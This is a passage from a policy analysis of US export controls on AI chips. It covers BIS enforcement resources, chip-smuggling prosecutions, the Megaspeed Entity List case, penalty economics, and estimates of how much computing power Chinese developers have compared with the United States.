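BIS also inspects buyers abroad. The Commerce Department's inspector general describes two kinds of these end-use checks, "pre-license checks" before a sale and "post-shipment verifications" after delivery (Commerce OIG, 2026). Officials need the host government's cooperation to carry them out. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which takes away licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

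The government's response depends partly on how much it can prove. A criminal conviction requires proof of wilful conduct and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. A civil penalty often does not require that proof. Adding a company to the Entity List takes much less evidence. A committee of officials from several departments must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities against US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

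### Staff, money and inspections

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the bureau's enforcement figures in July 2026. The table combines figures from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) with bureau-wide totals from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
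| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The number of officials abroad has already grown. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports 12 export control officers in June 2025, when Kessler was asking for 30. Most of the extra money for 2027 would pay for staff, including 290 more agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

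Kessler told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money at the time, but outside auditors have also found problems, not all caused by a lack of funds. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term plan for what staff it needed, even as its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its positions rose from 403 to 585.

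In recent years BIS has completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds of goods, while Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year. A Commerce OIG (2026) audit found that export control officers in China and Hong Kong verify less than 1% of the items that arrive there each year.

The task is less hopeless than these comparisons suggest. AI chips are valuable mainly in large groups, so 100,000 of them may be in a handful of buildings. BIS carries out far more inspections in a year than there are large AI data centres in Southeast Asia. It could visit every one of those centres if it knew where they were, made them a priority and had the host governments' permission.

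BIS has had trouble choosing which sites to inspect, and more inspectors will not help much if they go to the wrong ones. In its audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, Commerce OIG found problems in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, recorded the results of checks and completed action against suspected violators. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations. The audit covered a different type of trade and an earlier period, so it may not describe how BIS handles AI servers today.

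### The criminal cases

On 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants under the Trump administration, in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The table shows four of the main cases, based on the Justice Department's announcements.

| Case and date of announcement | Goods | Position at the time |
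|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Nvidia chips, including H100s | Two people charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent to China, plus attempted shipments of H100s and H200s | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, sent or about to be sent | One man and his company had pleaded guilty, and two others faced charges |
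| Super Micro servers, New York, March 2026 | Servers worth at least $510 million sent to China | Three people charged, one of them a fugitive |

The California case shows how ordinary records can expose a scheme. Prosecutors said ALX Solutions made more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies did not appear to have paid for the goods. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

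The alleged front in Florida was a property company that did no property business. According to prosecutors, two shipments of A100s reached China through third countries, and agents stopped two later ones. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of about 5,000, so the 400 chips that got through had a combined TPP of about 2 million. A Chinese company could rent six times that total in Malaysia today without its supplier needing a licence under the November 2026 rule.

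In Operation Gatekeeper, a larger case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu admitted using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. He faced up to ten years in prison. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China to Hsu and his company. Prosecutors accused two other men of helping to obtain or relabel chips for Chinese customers. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, intercepting some of the chips before they could leave the country.

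The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Trump's statement did not make Hsu's exports lawful, because exporting an H200 still requires a licence, but it made the government's position harder to explain to a jury or a foreign partner, since the department was treating as a danger a chip that the president was willing to let China buy.

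The Super Micro case matters most for data centres abroad. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside broker, but not Super Micro itself. A Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. If each chip and its share of the server cost about $43,000, roughly what Indosat paid in the INF Tech deal, that would be nearly 12,000 chips.

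According to the indictment, the defendants set up thousands of non-working copies of the servers to satisfy inspectors, including a US export control officer. These are allegations, but they show how an inspection that only counts machines can be fooled. To detect such copies, an inspector would have to see the servers running, read the identity of each chip electronically or compare the site's power use with what the equipment should need. Location verification would also help, because an empty case has no chip to respond to the check.

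All four cases involved people, companies or shipments in the United States, where American agents could search offices, obtain bank records and arrest suspects. A scheme run entirely between Taiwan, Malaysia and China would leave much less for them to find. The prosecutions show that large-scale smuggling happened, but they are a poor sample of how it is usually done.

### What is on record about Megaspeed

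Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the most important test of enforcement against a foreign operator. It was spun off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Press reports say it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. At $43,000 each, that would be about 107,000 chips, mostly for data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) places some of its offices in Johor.

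The US government has confirmed only the outline of its investigation. In the joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice gave this sequence:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
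- In the same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not publish the results of the inspection or say how many chips the officials saw. They had not announced any charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

BIS filed a rule on 23 November adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the rule, three of the companies are in Malaysia, three are in Singapore and one is in Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products. That wording follows the low legal standard for a listing and is not a finding that any diversion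 occurred.

### The allegations and the replies

Investigators have been looking into suspicions about Megaspeed's ownership and the possible smuggling of its chips to China. Much of the press coverage also concerns the company's rental of computing power to Chinese customers. These three issues require different evidence and have different legal consequences.

If Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence, it broke the law regardless of who owned it. A thorough inspection could test this by comparing sales records with the chips in its data centres. If its real parent was in China, every sale of advanced chips to it since November 2023 may have needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Investigators would have to establish ownership and control from company records, loans and communications, and would learn little from visiting a data centre. Renting chips in Malaysia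 to Chinese companies was generally lawful until November 2026, so customer records showing only such rentals would not prove a violation.

The second question involves Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which press reports have linked to Megaspeed's financing. One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes all six other companies as Megaspeed's affiliates, which may be wrong about Apex. A loan from a Chinese company does not by itself make the borrower Chinese under the headquarters test. A loan would matter more if the lender also controlled the sites, because BIS could then argue that the rental was a disguised sale.

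The companies reject the accusations. Megaspeed says it follows US and local law, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights, according to reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had made its own inquiry, visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that chips had gone elsewhere.

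Nvidia's statement is relevant evidence because its staff had seen the sites, but the company also had a commercial interest in the answer. It had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when it made the statement. The two positions are compatible if the "no sell" decision was a precaution during a government inquiry. The signals outside the company were still confusing, because Nvidia's directory showed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner even after the listing (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

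Police in Singapore found no offence under Singaporean law but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), and inquiries continue. The police finding does not settle whether anyone broke the EAR. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade American export controls.

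### Why the listing took until November 2026

The listing came 17 months after the inspection and possibly more than two years after the inquiry began. There can be good reasons to wait, since a listing alerts a suspect, who could then destroy records, and prosecutors may prefer to gather evidence first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case.

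吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, summarises other, less favourable press reports that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. But they did not date the handover to the Justice Department or describe any step between June 2025 and November 2026, so their account does not rule out a delay.

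Diplomacy probably played a part. Trump defended commerce secretary Howard Lutnick by saying that Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Faisal reports that Reuters found the Megaspeed listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. The gap suggests that BIS paused listings generally during the trade talks with Beijing, and not only in this case.

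Commerce ended the pause and posted the listing shortly after Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to make it decide on Megaspeed within 30 days. The government had relied partly on Nvidia for information about Megaspeed.

Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025 limited the damage from the delay by cutting off the most important supplier. But the decision bound only Nvidia. Until the listing, another chipmaker or a reseller with older Nvidia stock could still supply Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia without a licence, if it had no reason to suspect a Chinese parent or a forbidden use.

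### What the listing changed

Megaspeed already needed licences for new chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand when BIS listed it, because the November 2026 rule had introduced the five-country requirement four days earlier. The listing changed three things. BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed's licence applications. The licence requirement now covers every item subject to the EAR, even a spare fan or a cable. It also applies wherever Megaspeed operates, so the company cannot avoid it by moving to Japan.

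Megaspeed's listing has no footnote applying one of the Entity List versions of the FDP rule. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, doubted that BIS could block sales of foreign-made AI chips to the company without such a footnote. BIS replied that these sales were now unlawful wherever the chips were made.

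BIS appears to be right about the chips. The advanced computing FDP rule applies worldwide, so a Taiwanese-made AI chip is subject to the EAR whether or not any party to the sale is on the Entity List.

McGuire's point is stronger for the rest of the data centre. A network switch from a Vietnamese factory that uses American test equipment would be subject to the EAR under footnote 4, which covers any item. Without the footnote, the switch may fall outside the EAR, in which case the factory could supply Megaspeed freely. BIS could fix this by amending the listing.

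New companies create another gap in enforcement. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the restrictions on Megaspeed do not automatically cover a subsidiary that BIS has not named, so sellers have to spot the connection themselves.

### Fines, and who can be made to pay

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents rising penalties as proof of tougher enforcement. Kessler told Congress that they grew from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 figure includes both civil and criminal penalties, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

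Starting the comparison in 2024 makes the increase look larger than it was over a longer period. Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023. A few large settlements dominate each year's total, so the total is a poor measure of how many violations BIS detects. BIS has continued to seek large sums in 2026, including $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. Kessler said that by July, BIS's administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025.

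The settlements Kessler named involved Applied Materials, the design software company Cadence and Germany's Bosch. All three have large businesses in the United States and good reasons to maintain relations with its government. None is a data centre operator. The AI server cases he cited were criminal charges against individuals.

A simple calculation shows why fines work on such companies. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction. If a company thinks only about money, an illegal sale is unprofitable on average when

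chance of detection > profit margin ÷ 2

A manufacturer with a 10% margin should refuse a sale if it sees more than a 5% chance of paying the maximum penalty. A smuggler with a 60% margin should refuse only if the chance is above 30%. The actual penalty is often below the maximum, but a large manufacturer also risks its reputation and export privileges.

The formula does not work against a buyer in Johor with no American assets, because BIS has no easy way to collect the fine. It also depends on companies knowing the rules. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. That may lead to more accidental violations among smaller suppliers.

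### Reaching an operator with nothing in the United States

Suppose a company in Johor with no American staff, bank accounts or property rents its 10,000 H100s to a developer in Shenzhen without the licence it needs. US prosecutors can charge the company's directors, but cannot arrest them unless they travel to a country willing to hand them over. The charges make travel risky for the directors but do not stop the data centre from operating.

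Cutting off new chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to grow, because it will lose customers to competitors that can buy the next generation. The threat is much weaker if the company already has all the hardware it wants.

Refusing repairs and software works slowly. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives an idea of how often chips fail. In 54 days, 16,384 H100s had about 220 interruptions because of faults in the chips or their memory. Over a year, that is

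220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

If every such fault destroyed a chip and the Johor company could not replace any, it would still have about 7,500 of its 10,000 chips after three years. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a restart fixes some faults and independent workshops can repair chips. Reuters found in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia processors, although Nvidia could not legally sell or service them there. Existing software keeps working without updates, and anyone can download much of it.

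In 2022, BIS barred several Russian airlines from receiving aircraft parts and services. The airlines kept most of their Western-built planes in service by taking parts from other planes and buying through third countries, even though aircraft need far more maintenance than servers and an unsafe repair can kill people.

BIS's strongest tool is pressure on suppliers. The Johor company buys from server makers, network companies and maintenance contractors that usually need access to American technology or customers. Wherever they are based, these suppliers cannot lawfully service the chips if they know that the original sale broke the EAR. Even a rumour of an investigation can make them leave, because Nvidia's goodwill matters far more to them than one data centre. Nvidia itself is under pressure to do more. A week after the Megaspeed listing, and shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify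 in Congress, it announced expanded export control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

This pressure on suppliers depends on information. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the supplier's own senior staff helped the buyer, which a compliance department cannot easily stop. Suppliers that sell only electricity or floor space also have little reason to worry about BIS.

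The US Treasury can impose financial sanctions, which are stronger than the Entity List. It can freeze a foreign company's assets under US control and forbid Americans to deal with it, which also discourages foreign banks that need dollars from doing so. The Entity List does none of this. An American company can still buy services from Megaspeed, and a bank can still lend to it, as long as they do not help it obtain items in violation of the EAR. Financial sanctions would do more harm to a data centre with monthly debt payments, but they need a separate legal basis and could cause a larger dispute with Singapore or Malaysia.

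Only the host government can use force to enter a data centre, seize servers, obtain customer records and arrest managers. To do so it needs an offence under its own law, and breaking a US export rule may not be one. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. Because the charge was fraud, Singapore did not have to enforce American law. This approach would be harder to use if the supplier had known the truth.

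In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened foreign persons involved in evasion with Entity List designations and temporary export bans, and countries that tolerate evasion with measures of their own. The penalties for individual companies are easy to impose and mostly affect their future purchases. Measures against a country could push its government to send police into the data centre, but they would also hurt its honest companies, so the US government is unlikely to use them over a single operator.

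### Chips that are already installed

The Entity List restricts what a listed company can receive. It gives BIS no right to switch off or take back chips the company already has, and it does not forbid the company from selling computing power. Listing Megaspeed therefore did not remove any of the 107,000 working chips it may have.

Under other rules, Megaspeed would generally need a licence to send the chips to another country or to transfer them to another non-American company in Malaysia. It also needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to customers headquartered in China, and the deadline for existing services is 17 February 2027. BIS would probably refuse the application, given the listing.

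A company that ignores that deadline loses future American supplies, but BIS had already cut off Megaspeed's by listing it before the deadline, so its main threat no longer applies. BIS could still offer to lift the restrictions in return for cooperation, or act against Megaspeed's remaining suppliers. If neither works, it will be up to the authorities in the countries where the chips are installed to stop their use.

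## How much computing power still reaches Chinese developers

According to the best public estimates, Chinese companies could use computing power equal to about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The United States had roughly five times as much. More than half of the Chinese total came from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which are the hardest to count.

### Four supplies in one unit

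Chinese developers can buy American chips legally, buy smuggled ones, use Chinese chips or rent computing power in other countries. To add these up, researchers convert every chip into "H100 equivalents", a unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100)

Nvidia's H20, for example, is about 15% as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100 equivalents.

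ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) covers all four supplies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a more detailed estimate of smuggling, so the table uses that for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's figures for the rest. The figures are running totals up to about the end of 2025.

| Supply | H100 equivalents | Likely range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chipmakers' accounts |
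| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Criminal cases, press investigations and dealers in China |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of shipments |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centre deals, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | about 3.05 million | | |

With ChinaTalk's own smuggling figure of 452,000, the total is 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is 90% confident that the true total is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

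A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also reached about 2.8 million, working from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Its author did not know the first article's result but admits to a lot of guessing. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is at least plausible, because it falls between the totals for the three supplies inside China, which are 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 2 million with them.

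The unit measures arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Running a trained model for users also requires fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this. If each H20 counted as one H100, the Chinese total would rise to about 4.3 million. A measure that included memory speed would also raise the count for the newest American chips, because their memory is faster still.

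### Chips bought legally

Most of the legal purchases needed no licence at the time. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, nearly 240,000 of the slightly weakened A800s and H800s over the following year, and then 1.5 million H20s until April 2025. These figures are fairly reliable because Nvidia and AMD, as public companies, have to report their sales.

The licensed H200 sales of 2026 come on top of this. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If each cost about $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, equivalent to 80,000 H100s because the two models have the same arithmetic speed. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

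Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left China out of its next sales forecast.

Sales could have been much larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated earlier in 2026 that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before moving some production capacity to newer chips. It also argued that each exported H200 reduces American computing power by more than it adds to China's, because the same factory capacity could make a faster chip for an American customer. This is true only while factories cannot meet American demand.

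### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Only some chip smuggling is discovered, so researchers have to estimate the rest. Epoch AI first did this by looking at where chips leave legal trade. It collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluded attempts known to have failed, and counted about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro case and the chips allegedly missing at Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that total.

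Epoch AI then lowered the figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and raised it assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade. The result was about 530,000.

Epoch AI's other method was to multiply the number of chip dealers in China by their yearly sales. For 2024 it used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it reached a total of about 700,000 for the two years. It combined the results of the two methods to get 660,000.

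Some of the same cases appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The detection rate is also a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100 equivalents reached China in the known cases, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, but less than 190,000 at a rate of 80%.

An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers thought these data were probably unreliable.

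Customs records provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 74,000 chips at the $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid in the INF Tech deal. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large fits well with the criminal cases.

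There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Epoch AI thinks the recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling. Smuggled chips are somewhat less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia does not repair them.

### How Chinese are the Chinese chips?

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head came next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

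Some of the chips counted as "made in China" contain foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, accounts for about 500,000 H100 equivalents of the total. A study of Huawei by Epoch AI describes a teardown that found TSMC processor dies and South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the 910C. If all 910Cs contained foreign dies, chips with Chinese dies would supply less than about 400,000 H100 equivalents, because some of the other Chinese chips also contain TSMC dies.

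Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would add as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Memory is the main limit on production. About a third of the chips would depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers, and half would use slower memory that is easier to make in China. Only about 240,000 would have Chinese-made HBM.

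The new Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, but this takes a lot of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia provides 81,000 H100 equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. A campus with Nvidia chips in Johor provides about 1,230 per megawatt.

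Software is another obstacle. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

### What ByteDance, Alibaba and others rent

ChinaTalk estimated rented computing power by listing the foreign data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, estimating a range for each, and adding an allowance for unreported sites. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses through the American cloud company Oracle.

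King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese customers were renting between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower limit is based on deals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, she started with the about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners do not rent them out and chips that American AI developers use. She thinks the true number is close to the lower limit, but cloud companies do not publish it.

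ByteDance appears to be the largest customer. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits ByteDance's relationship with Oracle for making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. In 2026 ByteDance also arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani Cloud would own and operate in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani had been renting H100s to ByteDance there since February 2025.

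Less is known about Alibaba. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by Malaysia's YTL, according to Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Noah Tan writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan.

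The table compares the deals with public chip counts to the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold of 12 million TPP. The H100 equivalents count each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s. The multiples of the threshold are based on each chip's TPP, which is 36,000 for a B200 and 40,000 for the version in the GB200 racks used by INF Tech and ByteDance's Malaysian cluster.

| Customer and site | Chips | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
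|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 | 120 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 38,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (under consideration) | 7,000 | 18,000 | 21 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 6,000 | nearly 8 |

A campus in Johor may be much larger than any of these. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that the site grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026. That is nearly five times the size of a campus in Inner Mongolia that, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, ByteDance may be using.

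Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips in Johor. DayOne, the Singaporean company that runs the campus, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). If ByteDance also used 69% of the chips, it would have about 400,000 H100 equivalents there. This estimate is rough because DayOne has other sites and its revenue is not exactly proportional to the number of chips.

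### What China would lose if licences were refused

Nearly all of this rented computing power probably comes from rentals above the threshold. An operator can provide a Chinese customer with about 760 H100s before its supplier needs a licence, so reaching ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million would take about 1,350 separate rentals of that size. Nobody has reported close to that many, and the known deals are each far larger than 760 H100s.

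The new rule does not cover American data centres or commercial recommender systems. BIS has not estimated how much computing power the rule affects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

If BIS refused every licence and the exceptions turned out to be small, Chinese companies would lose up to a third of their computing power. It would be hard to replace with domestic chips, because 1.03 million H100 equivalents is more than Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Much of the rented hardware is also newer and faster than anything Chinese companies can legally buy.

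The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and receive results. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger problem.

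ByteDance intends to use the Malaysian cluster for research abroad and for its growing number of foreign customers, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China. A refusal could therefore hurt its international AI business more than its services at home, unless it moved foreign work to its chips in China.

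### The gap with the United States

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese chips, in China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. The US share of a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents would be about 14 million. That is seven times the 2 million inside China, or nearly five times China's total if its rented chips are included.

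Ownership is even more unequal. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google's TPU chips alone provided the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s, more than all four Chinese supplies combined.

The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's expected production.

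That comparison uses TPP, which counts the very fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newest chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the US advantage in computing power produced in 2026 would be 49 times if Blackwell chips were measured by their 4-bit speed, and 21 times if they were measured by their 8-bit speed.

### Shortages of chips, but models only months behind

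Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power seriously constrains them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip in 2026 that included visits to several developers, reports that shortages were holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. Such complaints are weak evidence on their own, because American cloud companies also say they have too few chips, but they are more convincing alongside the figures above.

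The models themselves are much closer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out models that American developers have not released.

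A three-month gap is surprisingly small for a country with a fifth of the computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a developer with a fifth of the computing power would need almost 18 months to match today's best model. So either something besides the general improvement in methods is helping Chinese developers, or the benchmarks understate the gap.

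### Why a small gap does not settle the question

The controls could be working even though the gap between Chinese and American models is small, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell the relevant ones in China. At $30,000 each, that would pay for about 470,000 H200s, more than half of Huawei's expected output in H100 equivalents. With that many more chips, ByteDance might have caught up with or overtaken American developers, or it might have used most of the chips for video recommendations.

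Efficiency also makes the gap hard to interpret. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with much less computing power than its rivals had used for comparable models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that a shortage of chips probably encouraged many such gains in efficiency. If so, the controls partly defeated their own purpose. But American developers can apply the published methods to many more chips, so greater efficiency does not necessarily favour the side with fewer chips.

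Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can also narrow the gap. It takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, and US officials have accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. A model that depends on distillation can come close to the leader but will have trouble getting ahead. If Chinese developers are relying on distillation, a three-month gap would reflect how quickly they can copy American models, and more chips for China might not change it much.

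Benchmarks also test only one copy of a model, so they do not show how many people a company can serve, how quickly or at what price. Each additional user needs more computing power. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Lower prices in China explain part of the difference, and some Chinese companies give their models away. But the difference would also be consistent with Chinese developers being able to build a good model but lacking the computing power to run it for hundreds of millions of people doing demanding work.

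One copy of a good model may be enough to defeat the controls if their purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from the Chinese military. The number of users matters more if the purpose is to protect America's commercial lead, and by that measure the controls look more successful.

### The case that the controls work

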